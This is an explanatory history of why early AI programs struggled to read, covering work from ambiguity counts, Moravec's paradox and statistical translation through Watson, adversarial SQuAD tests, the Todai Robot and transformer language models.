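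A narrower conclusion is also possible, since a program might learn a skill from examples even if nobody can write down its rules. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart distinguish a school of AI that used logic and studied problem solving from another that used statistics, studied learning and simulated the interactions of neurons. Hubert also had doubts about learning from examples. He suspected that a network would not generalise as people do unless it also had human needs and something like a human body.

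### Ambiguous sentences

By the 1980s, programs that parsed English had run into ambiguity, a problem that was easier to measure. Church and Patil (1982), in *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity*, found that natural-looking sentences could have hundreds or thousands of possible grammatical structures. Much of this ambiguity came from prepositional phrases, such as "in the park" and "with a telescope", because each can attach to several earlier parts of the sentence.

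"She saw the boy with a telescope" has two interpretations, since either of them may have the telescope. "She saw the boy in the park with a telescope" has five:

1. She was in the park when she saw him, and she used the telescope.
2. She used the telescope to see the boy who was in the park.
3. The boy she saw was in the park and had the telescope.
4. The boy she saw was in the park that has a telescope.
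5. She was in the park that has a telescope when she saw him.

If n phrases follow a verb and its object in this way, the number of structures is

(2n + 2)! / ((n + 1)! × (n + 2)!)

where the exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers up to that one. For n = 2 this is 720 / (6 × 24), or 5.

| Prepositional phrases | Structures |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 4 | 42 |

These are the Catalan numbers, which also count the ways of placing brackets in a formula. The number of structures depends partly on the verb. "Put the block in the box on the table" contains two phrases but has only two structures, because "put" requires one of the phrases to specify the block's destination. Church and Patil tested the prediction with a parser, which found 4,862 structures for a sentence with nine phrases in a row.

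When different parts of a sentence are ambiguous, the numbers of possible readings multiply. In "The man on the hill saw the boy with a telescope yesterday in the morning", "with a telescope" can attach in two ways and the two time expressions can attach in three, so the sentence has six possible structures. If a word can be either a noun or a verb, the total is the number of structures with the noun plus the number with the verb.

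These numbers are not enough to explain why reading was hard, because chess has far more possibilities. Four phrases give 42 structures, while one move by each player in chess gives about a thousand positions. Samuel's checkers program could examine thousands of positions on 1950s computers. Church and Patil also showed that a parser can count the phrases and look up the full set of structures in a table instead of building them one at a time, then wait for information that rules some out.

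The lack of a usable evaluation function explains the gap better than the number of possibilities does. Shannon could score a chess position by counting pieces and giving them rough weights. To score the five interpretations above, a program would have to estimate how likely each situation is. The grammar allows exactly the same structures whether the sentence ends "with a telescope" or "with a dog", but a reader of the second version doesn't consider that she used the dog to see him.

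A programmer could write a crude rule for choosing a sentence's structure, such as attaching each phrase to the nearest noun. Shannon's formula was crude too, but a chess program can partly correct it by searching further ahead, where a bad move may lose a piece. A parser that chooses the wrong structure can reach the end of the sentence without any similar sign of its mistake. The ambiguity explanation therefore depends on the missing-knowledge explanation, since the many possible structures are a serious problem only because the program lacks the facts to choose among them.

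### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox.

Moravec explained the gap by evolution. Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to refine the parts of the brain that animals use to see and move, and people are so good at both that they don't notice the difficulty. Moravec believed that abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old and called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought". Abstract thought seems hard because people are still bad at it, so a machine does not have to be very sophisticated to compete.

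Minsky had made a related point in *The Society of Mind* (1986), writing that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". Steven Pinker, a psychologist who studies language, summarized the general lesson of AI research as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard" in *The Language Instinct* (1994).

Minsky's version is about awareness, and it explains why early researchers underestimated how hard reading is. A person who takes "its head" to mean the horse's head doesn't notice using knowledge about barns. Moravec's version goes further by tying the difficulty of building a skill to how long ago the skill evolved.

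The age of a skill is a poor explanation for why machines had trouble with language. Vision is hundreds of millions of years old, but most estimates put human language at a few hundred thousand years or less, and people have been writing for only about 5,000 years, roughly as long as they have played board games. If younger skills were easier for machines, reading should have been among the first skills they mastered. Moravec's examples of difficult skills were perception and mobility, and his argument fits those much better.

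A defender of the evolutionary explanation could answer that reading depends on older abilities, such as recognising what other people want or knowing how objects behave. This is plausible, and Moravec did say that reasoning rests on older knowledge of the world. But then language was difficult because of the knowledge a reader brings to it. Evolution explains how people came to have that knowledge, while the missing-knowledge explanation accounts for the programs' failure.

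Recent critics have questioned whether the paradox exists at all. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in January 2026, in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, that nobody has ever tested it. A fair test would need a sample of all tasks, with a measure of how hard each one is for people and for machines. Researchers instead remember two kinds of task that interest them:

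| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Playing tic-tac-toe, judging how bright a picture is | Playing soccer |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

Programmers routinely solve tasks that are easy for both people and machines, like tic-tac-toe, but nobody writes about them. Few serious researchers spend their careers on tasks that are hard for both, like predicting hit songs. If we leave out both kinds, the remaining examples are web search, which is hard for people and easy for machines, and soccer, which is the reverse, so human and machine difficulty seem to be opposites. The online essay *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* similarly attributes the pattern to the examples that come most easily to mind. It also distinguishes Moravec's original claim, about how much computation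 perception needs, from the popular rule that whatever is hard for people is easy for computers.

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) defends a weaker version of the paradox, in which a task's difficulty for people is at best a weak guide to its difficulty for machines. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they could not outline each cat in a photograph as well as a person can until the 2010s. This version withstands Narayanan's objection because it does not claim that tasks harder for people are easier for machines.

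Narayanan's argument about the choice of tasks works well against the paradox as a general law, because it explains why people generalized from a few striking contrasts. But it doesn't explain the gap between games and language. Far more people worked on machine translation than on checkers, and the checkers program still did better, so the gap didn't come from neglect of language.

### Answers a machine can check

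Narayanan suggests that the limit on machine reasoning may be the lack of verifiers, meaning ways to check automatically whether an answer is right. A chess program can play millions of games and get the result of each one immediately, but there is no equally quick way to tell which of a million legal arguments are good.

Early AI showed the same difference. Samuel's program and Logic Theorist could check their own success, whereas Carroll had needed trained raters to compare translations. If a translation program tried a thousand rules, people had to read the results to find out which ones had helped.

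Even a correct answer is weak evidence of comprehension. STUDENT got the right number of gallons for a trip between New York and Boston without comparing the cities, and a tester who checked only the answer would have missed the error. A checkers program can't win by misunderstanding the rules in a similar way, because illegal moves don't count.

Automatic checking is not enough by itself, however. Chess had as clear a test of success as checkers, but chess programs in 1960 still lost to children. Computers can also quickly check proposed solutions to thousands of "NP-complete" problems, but nobody has found a fast way to produce those solutions. Fitting classes into the fewest possible time slots leads to such problems. A test of success helps only if a program finds good answers often enough to learn from them.

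The explanation also assumes that language offers no automatic test, which is true of comprehension as a whole but not of all its parts. A program could compare its translation with an existing human one, or guess a missing word in a printed sentence and then check the answer. Both tests could score the program without a human judge, though neither would show that it had understood the text. Early researchers had few machine-readable texts to use for such tests.

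### Computing power and data

Another possible explanation is that some early methods were sound and failed only because the machines were too small. In his reply to Dreyfus, Papert asked if machines a thousand or even a million times larger might succeed, supposing that the failures of the 1960s did show certain tasks to be beyond the computers of the time. Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about every possible digital computer from what Papert called the "puny machines" of the first decade.

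STUDENT filled almost all the memory of the computer Bobrow used, so memory was a real constraint. The best evidence for Papert's view comes from chess, where Deep Blue used the same basic search as earlier programs on much faster hardware. Moravec had also argued since 1976 that perception needed far more computing power than researchers had, and Narayanan points out that the main ideas behind later success in object recognition existed by the 1980s, but researchers needed suitable processors to make them work.

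Extra speed helps some programs much more than others. Samuel's best method had 2.6 choices per ply, so a computer a thousand times faster could search about seven plies deeper in the same time. With six choices per ply, it could search fewer than four plies deeper. In chess and checkers, a few more plies make a noticeably stronger player. On a computer a million times faster, STUDENT would have answered sooner, but it would still have given the same answer for Paris and Peking as for New York and Boston. Cyc's general theorem prover kept running out of time for decades while computers became vastly faster. More computing power could not have enabled programs to read without a method for using it to interpret text better.

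Shortage of data is a separate problem, since even a good learning method needs enough examples. Suppose a researcher in the 1960s had wanted a program to learn from a million words of text which words follow which. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million possible pairs. The text contains fewer than a million pairs, so it would include at most 1 percent of the possibilities, and most of those only once. Many of the missing pairs would be nonsense, but others would be good English, and the program would have no way to tell them apart.

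Lenat did not think more text would help. He wrote in 1995 that statistics about which words occur together could not settle questions such as what "they" refers to in a sentence about police arresting demonstrators. In another of his examples, a typing error has Huck resting his bare toes on a warm, rough, wooden "sock". Socks and toes often appear in the same sentence, so a program that only counted such pairs might accept the word. A reader knows that socks aren't made of wood and that the writer meant "dock". This is a good objection to counting words that share a sentence, but a program could also count how often "wooden" comes before "dock" and before "sock". Lenat had shown that a simple statistical method was weak and drawn a conclusion about statistics in general, much as Papert had accused Dreyfus of doing with algorithms.

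### What should close the gap

The explanations lead to different predictions about what would let a program read, and each prediction could turn out to be wrong.

| Explanation | What should close the gap | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | A large store of everyday facts that a program can use quickly | A program with the facts still misreads ordinary text |
| Tacit skill | Practice and examples, perhaps with a body, but never written rules | A program reads well by following rules that people wrote |
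| Ambiguity | A reliable way to score competing interpretations | Programs choose the right structure but still miss the point |
| Evolution | Progress on older skills first, so perception and movement come before abstract language | Programs read well while robots still move clumsily |
| Checkable success | An automatic test that rewards better reading | A good test is available, but reading does not improve |
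| Computing power and data | Much larger computers and collections of text | Reading stays poor as both grow |

One system could satisfy several of these predictions at once, as language models later did. A program that learns to guess missing words from a huge collection of text has more data and computing power than STUDENT had, and it can check every guess automatically. It may also pick up facts about horses and barns without anyone entering them by hand, because those facts sometimes improve its guesses. Its success would make it hard to tell which shortage had held the earlier programs back. But it would suggest that Lenat's plan to write the facts first and leave reading until later had the order wrong.

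## Learning from data, 1988–2017

From the late 1980s, researchers had much faster computers and large collections of electronic text. They stopped writing every rule themselves and let programs learn from examples. By 2017, one such program had beaten one of the world's best Go players, and others could translate a web page in seconds for free. But programs that answered questions about a paragraph still failed when someone added one irrelevant sentence to it.

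### Deep Blue and Chinook

In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match. Kasparov had won their first match 4–2 the year before. Deep Blue used the search method that Shannon had described in 1950. According to design slides from the processor conference Hot Chips, it ran on 30 connected computers with 16 special chess chips each and examined an average of 200 million positions a second.

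Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions in three minutes. If each position has 30 legal moves, that covers every line of play for just over seven plies. Alpha-beta pruning can roughly double the depth if the program examines the best moves first. The designers wanted the chips to score every feature that chess books recommend, and they added terms to correct known weaknesses of chess computers. Deep Blue therefore learned little from data and got most of its chess knowledge from what people had written.

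Deep Blue's match was weak evidence about anything except chess, since its chips could only generate chess moves and score chess positions. Murray Campbell, one of the computer's developers, considered chess a good measure of AI's effectiveness, according to Wikipedia's *Deep Blue (chess computer)*.

Chinook, the University of Alberta's checkers program, also depended on search. It lost its first match against Marion Tinsley in 1992 by two wins to four, with 33 draws. By the 1994 rematch, according to American Scientist, it was searching at least 19 plies ahead and had a database of the outcomes of all positions with eight or fewer pieces, about 444 billion. It could look up the result of endings such as two kings against one, which Samuel's program had struggled to win. Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the project, thought the main lesson of such programs was that heavy search could produce excellent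 play with very little knowledge of the game.

### AlphaGo

This lesson did not carry over to Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, so Deep Blue's 36 billion positions would cover only four plies. Go also lacks a rough scoring formula like Shannon's. A knight is worth about three pawns almost anywhere on a chessboard, but all Go stones are alike, and whether a group survives may depend on stones on the far side of the board.

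DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, had its program AlphaGo learn to judge positions with neural networks. A neural network turns numbers into other numbers using many adjustable weights, and training changes the weights to reduce its errors on examples. AlphaGo had two main networks:

- The policy network estimated how likely a strong player was to choose each move. It learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players, then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself.
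- The value network estimated who would win from a given position. It learned from positions in games that AlphaGo had played against itself, so the program already had the final result of each one.

AlphaGo used both networks to guide its search. In simplified form, it explored the move with the highest value of

average result so far + P / (1 + number of times explored)

where P is the policy network's probability for the move, and results run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B a probability of 0.3. Before any exploration, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.3, so the program explores A. If A's average result after five explorations is only 0.1, its score falls to 0.1 + 0.6/6, or 0.2, and the program turns to B. It therefore starts with moves that strong players would consider but doesn't persist with them if they turn out badly.

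In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Unlike Samuel's program, AlphaGo's networks learned useful features from examples, so no expert had to put them into words. This fits the narrower version of Dreyfus's argument, that a machine may need practice to acquire skills nobody can write down as rules.

AlphaGo still relied on exact rules and an automatic test of success, as Samuel's program had, and reading comprehension offered neither.

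### Statistical translation

In the late 1980s, IBM researchers proposed that a program could learn to translate from existing human translations. Their first paper on the idea appeared in 1988, according to *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (1993). Warren Weaver had suggested using statistics in 1949, but researchers soon dropped the approach. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990), Brown, Cocke and colleagues blamed weak computers and a shortage of electronic text, and noted that computers had become about 100,000 times faster since 1950.

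To translate a French sentence f, their program looks for the English sentence e that is most probable given f. A standard rule of probability, Bayes' theorem, gives

P(e | f) = P(e) × P(f | e) / P(f)

Since P(f) is the same for every English candidate, the program can ignore it and choose the e that maximises

P(e) × P(f | e)

P(e) is the probability of meeting the English sentence at all, and P(f | e) is the probability that a translator who started with e would write f. Suppose the French phrase is *le chien noir*, and the program has three candidates with the following invented probabilities:

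| English candidate | P(e), per million | P(f given e) | Product, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| the black dog | 8 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| the dog black | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| the black cat | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

Of the three phrases, "the black cat" is the most common in English, and "the dog black" best matches the French word order. Multiplying the two scores favours "the black dog", which is both good English and a good match. Splitting the problem this way means that the part that matches words doesn't have to produce good English word order.

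P(e) came from a language model, which estimated each word's probability from the words just before it. Brown and colleagues tested such a model by itself. They took 38 sentences of up to ten words, scrambled the words and had the program choose the most probable order. It restored 24 sentences exactly and reordered eight more without changing their meaning. It also turned "In our organization research has two missions" into "In our missions research organization has two", which contains plausible three-word sequences but makes no sense as a whole.

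To estimate P(f | e), the program needed sentences in both languages. Canadian law requires parliament to publish its debates in English and French, which gave the researchers about three million pairs of sentences. Nobody had marked which French word went with which English one, so the program had to work this out. A simplified example with two pairs, "the house" with *la maison* and "the flower" with *la fleur*, shows how:

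1. The program starts with every match equally likely. In the first pair, it gives "the" half the credit for *la* and half for *maison*, and "house" gets the other halves.
2. It adds up the credit over both pairs. "The" now has 1 for *la* and 0.5 each for *maison* and *fleur*, so its estimated probability of producing *la* is 50 percent. "House" has a probability of 50 percent for each of *la* and *maison*.
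3. It divides the credit again using these estimates. *Maison* is twice as likely to come from "house" as from "the", so "house" gets two-thirds of the credit for it.
4. The new totals raise the probability that "the" produces *la* to 60 percent, and that "house" produces *maison* to 57 percent. Further rounds push both towards 100 percent.

The full model also estimated how many French words each English word produced and where they went in the sentence. From 40,000 pairs of sentences, the program learned that "the" usually becomes *le* or *la*, and that "not" most often becomes two words, typically *ne* and *pas*. It gave *bravo* a 99 percent probability as the translation of "hear", because English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" to approve of a speech where French-speaking members shout "Bravo!" The program found this pattern without any information about hearing, approval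 or parliaments.

Brown and colleagues then had their system translate 73 new French sentences that used a small vocabulary. Four translations matched the official English exactly, 18 gave the same meaning in other words, and 13 were acceptable translations of the French but differed in meaning from the official version. They counted these 35 as reasonable, a success rate of 48 percent. Another 27 were ungrammatical, such as "You need of the whole benefits available", where the official version was "You need all the help you can get". One of the researchers corrected the imperfect translations with 776 keystrokes, compared with 1,916 to type all the official versions from scratch. The keystroke count overstates the savings, however, because an editor also has to read both sentences and find the mistakes.

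The main advantage over the 1954 demonstration was that nobody had to write codes for individual words. The statistical program could assign probabilities to several translations of a word, and more text could improve those estimates. By 2012, Google and Microsoft were using the method in their public translation services.

It did not solve the problem Bar-Hillel had raised with "The inkstand was in the pen". The language model in IBM's translation experiment used only pairs of neighbouring words, so it could not connect the pen with an inkstand four words away, let alone compare their sizes.

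In a test reported in American Scientist, Google's translation service rendered the French proverb *Chat échaudé craint l'eau froide* as "A scalded cat fears cold water". A human translator might have written "Once burned, twice shy", which keeps the proverb's meaning but not its image. The article also defends the statistical method on the grounds that grammar books and dictionaries are themselves based on texts, and that children learn languages largely by hearing them used. Learning from text is therefore not obviously a worse route to understanding than following handwritten rules.

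In 2014, researchers at Google and the University of Montreal built translation systems from neural networks. One network turned the source sentence into lists of numbers, and another used these to produce the translation one word at a time. The Montreal system could also give more weight to different source words at each step. These systems addressed two weaknesses that Brown and colleagues had listed in the IBM program. That program treated *va*, *vais* and *vont*, forms of the French verb "to go", as unrelated words, whereas a neural network can learn similar numbers for words that appear in similar contexts. A neural network can also use the whole sentence to choose each word. Google started moving its public service to neural translation in late 2016, and the output became much more fluent. This fluency made the remaining errors harder to notice, which was the danger Bar-Hillel had seen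 in smooth machine translation.

### Watson

In February 2011, IBM's question-answering system Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two record-breaking champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* The show's clues can be about almost anything, a far wider range than the Baseball program of about 1960 could handle, and many contain puns or indirect descriptions.

Watson chose an answer in four steps:

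1. It analysed the clue to find out what kind of thing it asked for, such as a city or a household object.
2. It searched its stored encyclopedias, news articles and other texts for candidate answers, often collecting hundreds.
3. Many separate scoring programs rated the evidence for each candidate. One might check whether it was the right kind of thing, and another whether a passage mentioning it resembled the clue.
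4. Watson combined the ratings using weights it had learned from old clues with known answers. This gave each candidate a confidence score, and Watson pressed its buzzer only if the best score was high enough.

One of Watson's clues asked for an object on your wall that is right twice a day even when it is broken. Suppose two scorers rate "clock" 0.9 for being found on walls and 0.8 for appearing near similar wording, while "calendar" gets 0.9 and 0.1. If the second rating counts double, "clock" gets 2.5 and "calendar" gets 1.1. Brian Hayes, writing in American Scientist, could not tell whether Watson had reasoned about 12-hour clocks or found the phrase "right twice a day" in a list of riddles, and either would have produced the same answer.

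In the televised match, a clue in the category "U.S. Cities" described a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle of that war. The correct answer was Chicago, but Watson answered "Toronto", with low confidence. A person who didn't know the answer would still have ruled out a Canadian city, but Watson treated the category as one weak piece of evidence among many.

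David Ferrucci, who led the team that built Watson, later founded the company Elemental Cognition. In *Why is AI so confused by language?*, he argues that reading programs lack a mental model, an inner picture of where things are, what causes what and why people act. One of his examples is a kindergarten story in which Enzo falls during a race and Mia, who is almost at the finish line, runs back to help him. A reader pictures Mia ahead of Enzo, understands that she has to be next to him to help him up, and infers that she may lose the race by going back.

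His team asked XLNet, a 2019 language model, more than 200 questions about space, time, causes and motives in this story. It got about 20 percent right, although its reported score on an ordinary reading test was over 80 percent. An earlier post for Elemental Cognition compares another language model, BERT, to a student who has skipped class and skims the text for words from the question. Asked about two children's mint plants, BERT answered that one plant was in a child's bedroom when she bought it, and that it had too little light because its leaves were brown.

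Ferrucci tested these newer systems, not Watson. He also had a commercial interest in the argument because his company was developing an alternative. His criticism still applies to Watson in cases where it chose an answer because words in a passage resembled those in the clue.

### Tests for shallow reading

It is hard to tell comprehension from good guessing on an ordinary reading test, so several researchers designed tests on which shortcuts would fail. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, based on the sentence about councilmen who refuse some women a permit. Each schema has two versions that differ in a word or short phrase, and the difference changes which of two parties a pronoun refers to. The pronoun must fit both parties grammatically, and the right answer must be obvious to people.

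In one schema, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too big. If "small" replaces "big", "it" means the suitcase. A program that always picks the first noun, or always picks the noun nearest the pronoun, gets only one version right and scores 50 percent on the pair. The design works only if word associations don't give away the answer. If texts often mention protesters and revolution together, for example, a program might get a schema about protesters right without reasoning about why officials refuse permits.

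The 2016 contest had two planned rounds. The first used pronoun problems mostly adapted from existing texts, and any program that scored 90 percent would go on to a second round of real Winograd schemas. No program qualified. The winner answered 35 of the 60 problems correctly, or 58 percent. Guessing would have scored about 27, or 45 percent, because some problems had more than two possible answers, so the winner's eight extra correct answers are weak evidence of any skill.

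At the same time, programs seemed close to human performance on a larger test. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) has 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, and every answer is a string of words in the paragraph. The usual score, F1, measures how many words a program's answer shares with the correct one. If the correct answer is "John Elway" and the program replies "quarterback John Elway", two of the program's three words are correct, and it has included both of the two words in the correct answer. F1 combines these two fractions into a score of 80 percent. By 2017 the best program averaged 84.7 percent, compared with 91.2 percent for people.

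*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) tested whether such programs could be misled by a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. In one example, the question asked for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and a leading program correctly answered "John Elway". The researchers added a sentence to the end of the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The program changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

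They generated such sentences in four steps:

1. Change important words in the question. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Pick a false answer of the same type as the right one, such as "Central Park".
3. Turn the altered question and the false answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
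4. Have people correct the grammar and reject any sentence that would contradict the right answer.

For each question, the main test used whichever of up to five such sentences lowered the score most. The average F1 score of sixteen published programs fell from 75.4 to 36.4 percent. People's scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5 percent, but much of that drop came from counting only the worst of several attempts, which picks up occasional careless mistakes. When Jia and Liang instead added one randomly chosen sentence, people's scores fell only to 89.2 percent, while the programs' average fell to about 47 percent.

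In a harsher version, the researchers let a search procedure add any ten words, even if they made no sense, and the average score of four programs fell from 75.7 to 6.7 percent. This shows that a program could score high on SQuAD without being able to tell an answer from a sentence with similar words. It does not measure how often the programs would fail on ordinary text, because the added words were chosen to make them fail.

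Jia and Liang call this weakness overstability, because the programs treated sentences with different meanings as the same. Some programs also failed when a question was reworded without changing its meaning. *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?* (2019), a chapter of Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis's book *Rebooting AI*, describes a 2018 test of Google Talk to Books, a service that searched 100,000 books for sentences that might answer a question. Asked who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver, it named Judas in six of its twenty answers. When "30 coins" replaced "30 pieces of silver", Judas appeared in only two answers, and when "sold out" also replaced "betrayed", he appeared in none.

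SQuAD's paragraphs originally always contained an answer, which made shallow reading easier. A program could pick the most promising words without checking whether the paragraph answered the question. The test's creators later added questions with no answer in the paragraph, according to *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019), so a program also had to recognise when it should not answer.

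### Learned templates for word problems

In 2014 Nate Kushman and three colleagues applied machine learning to the kind of algebra problem that STUDENT had tackled fifty years earlier. Their program learned from problems that students had posted on a website, each paired with the correct equations or answer. It made templates by replacing the numbers and unknowns in those equations with blanks. To solve a new problem, it picked a template and filled in the blanks, using weights learned from the examples.

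Suppose a shop sells cups for $3 and mugs for $4. It sells 20 items for $68 altogether. How many of each did it sell? A suitable template is

u₁ + u₂ = n₁

n₂ × u₁ + n₃ × u₂ = n₄

The program has to work out that 20 belongs in n₁, 68 in n₄ and the two prices in n₂ and n₃, and that u₁ and u₂ are the numbers of cups and mugs. Ordinary algebra then gives 12 cups and 8 mugs. If the program swapped 20 and 68, it would solve the wrong equations just as easily.

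The program solved about 69 percent of a collection of 514 problems. This was an advance on STUDENT's handwritten rules because the program could handle sentences that nobody had rephrased for it. But the collection included only problems whose equation template appeared at least six times. The program could not build a new set of equations, so it could not solve a problem by combining two familiar ideas, as a good student would, if no training example had the same structure.

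The program could also fail because it lacked a fact. In the earlier problem about a bus with twelve passengers, a template for subtracting five and adding two gives nine. To count the driver, the program would need another template with an extra 1 in it, and some way to tell that the question is about people, not just passengers. It had no general knowledge about buses from which to work this out.

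### The Todai Robot

Most of these projects tested one ability at a time. In 2011, Japan's National Institute of Informatics started a broader one, the Todai Robot project, led by the mathematician Noriko Arai. It aimed to build a system that could pass the entrance examination of the University of Tokyo, known as Todai, by 2021. Thousands of students took the practice examinations, which covered several school subjects, so the results were the closest thing to a measured profile of AI's abilities before transformers became common.

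The scores below come from the National Institute of Informatics' *センター試験模試 6 科目で偏差値 50 以上* (2016), a press release on that year's practice examinations. Japanese schools report a "deviation value", which is 50 for an average student and rises by 10 for each standard deviation above the average. In multiple-choice world history, for instance, the standard deviation was about 20 points, so a score of 77, about 32 points above average, gives a deviation value of 66.

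| Subject | Type of exam | Score | Student average | Deviation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics IA | Multiple choice | 70/100 | 54.4 | 57.8 |
| Mathematics IIB | Multiple choice | 59/100 | 46.5 | 55.5 |
| Mathematics, science course | Written | 80/120 | 30.8 | 76.2 |
| World history | Multiple choice | 77/100 | 44.8 | 66.3 |
| World history | Written | 16/60 | 14.5 | 51.8 |
| Japanese history | Multiple choice | 52/100 | 47.3 | 52.9 |
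| English, written paper | Multiple choice | 95/200 | 92.9 | 50.5 |
| English, listening | Multiple choice | 14/50 | 26.3 | 36.2 |

On the multiple-choice exam, the world history score was higher than the score on either mathematics paper, so these results don't fit a simple rule that machines are better with numbers than with words. The format explains part of this, because the history program could compare each option with stored facts and did not have to explain anything. Arai told the Government of Japan (2016) that the developers had also given it several thousand examples of common-sense knowledge, such as that people cannot bring about events after they die. On the written exam, the program got 3 of 20 points for an essay of up to 540 characters, while the average student got 4.6.

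Deviation values from the two exams are not directly comparable. About 120,000 students took the same combination of subjects in the multiple-choice exam, while the written exam was practice for the University of Tokyo's entrance exam and attracted far fewer candidates, most of them probably strong. This makes the program's result in written mathematics, where it completely solved four of the six problems, more impressive.

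It solved mathematics problems in two stages, as STUDENT had. A group led by Nagoya University built the part that translated Japanese sentences into formulas, and a group led by Fujitsu built the part that solved them. The solver's main method was quantifier elimination, which turns a statement about unknown numbers into an equivalent one with fewer unknowns. For example, the statement "there is a real number x for which x² + bx + 1 = 0" is true exactly when b² − 4 is at least 0, so the program can drop x and work only with b. According to Fujitsu (2016), the method works across many areas of school mathematics but cannot handle trigonometric functions directly, so the team found ways to convert common trigonometric problems.

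The language half needed much more specialised work. *東大２次模試の数学で偏差値 76.2を記録！* (2016), from Nagoya University and the National Institute of Informatics, describes a larger dictionary that covered small grammatical words as well as mathematical terms. It also describes methods for interpreting a formula from the surrounding text and for telling sentences that state conditions from those that ask questions.

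On the multiple-choice mathematics papers, people corrected some of the program's translations into formulas, mainly where the dictionary lacked entries or the program had resolved an ambiguity wrongly. Without these corrections, it would have scored 43 on each paper, below the student average, instead of 70 and 59. The algebra was the same either way, so the program would have lost those points by failing to read the questions correctly. The physics score of 62 out of 100 depended even more on human help, because people converted all the text into a form the program could use. The written mathematics paper for science students needed no such help.

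The developers gave the project one nickname, Torobo-kun, but each subject had its own program or group of programs. Teams from universities and companies each chose a subject, and the project counted the best result in each subject. Nihon Unisys, a computer company, entered multiple-choice world history, while a different group worked on the essays. Six organisations worked on English. The table therefore describes a field rather than one system, as does the comparison of Samuel's program with Baseball, even though the project reported a single total of 525 points out of 950, a deviation value of 57.1. A student with this result would have had at least an 80 percent chance of getting into some course at 512 of Japan's 584 private universities, but not at the University of Tokyo.

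Arai blamed the shortfall on the software's limited reading comprehension, according to the news report *AI project shifting focus after robot flunks university exam again* (2016). The English score was almost exactly average in 2016, but English soon improved the most. The National Institute of Informatics' *AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam* reports that in 2019 a program from the telecommunications company NTT scored 185 out of 200 on the written English paper of the real national examination.

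## Language models reverse the order, 2018–2026

In 2019, NTT's program scored 185 out of 200 on Japan's English examination, and other programs began to solve Winograd's pronoun problems almost as well as people do. These other programs were language models built on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. By 2020 the American company OpenAI had a language model that wrote convincing news stories but got about three-quarters of its four-digit sums wrong. By late 2026 OpenAI's models were writing proofs of famous unsolved problems, and mathematicians were struggling to follow them.

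### Predicting the next word

The language model in IBM's translation experiment looked only at pairs of neighbouring words. A transformer can use everything in a passage of many hundreds of words. A model that writes text works in these steps:

1. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers that also reflects its position.
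2. In each layer of the network, the model updates every token's list with information from earlier tokens. It calculates how much to take from each one, a step called attention.
3. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
4. During training, a separate program compares these probabilities with the token that really came next, and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable.

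Attention helps with the kind of ambiguity Bar-Hillel described. When a model processes his story about Little John, it might take 60 percent of the new information for "pen" from "toy" and "box", and 10 percent from "John". If the story had been about an inkstand, "pen" would get a different list of numbers, and the model would predict different words after it. Because the lists also reflect word positions, a model can distinguish "The pen was in the inkstand" from "The inkstand was in the pen".

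Nobody has to mark the model's guesses, since the text already contains the right answers. In an example from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, a model given "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he" should rate "deserved" and "expected" as likely next words and "grapes" as very unlikely. Grammar is enough to reject "grapes", but a model needs some information about how people talk about grades to rate "deserved" above "swam". OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had about 175 billion weights for storing such regularities.

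### Winograd schemas

A language model can answer a Winograd schema without any rule for pronouns. One schema is "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too big", where the task is to decide what "it" refers to. A tester replaces "it" with each candidate and has the model calculate the probability of the words that follow. If "is too big" has a probability of 0.004 after "because the trophy" and 0.001 after "because the suitcase", the tester counts "the trophy" as the model's answer. If "small" replaces "big", the probability should be higher after "because the suitcase".

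A system first beat chance on the original collection of schemas in 2018, scoring 57.1 percent, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports scores of 72.5 percent in May 2019 and 90.1 percent that November. Both models had learned from large amounts of general text before their developers trained them further, or fine-tuned them, on similar pronoun problems. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 88.3 percent without fine-tuning or examples to follow, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).

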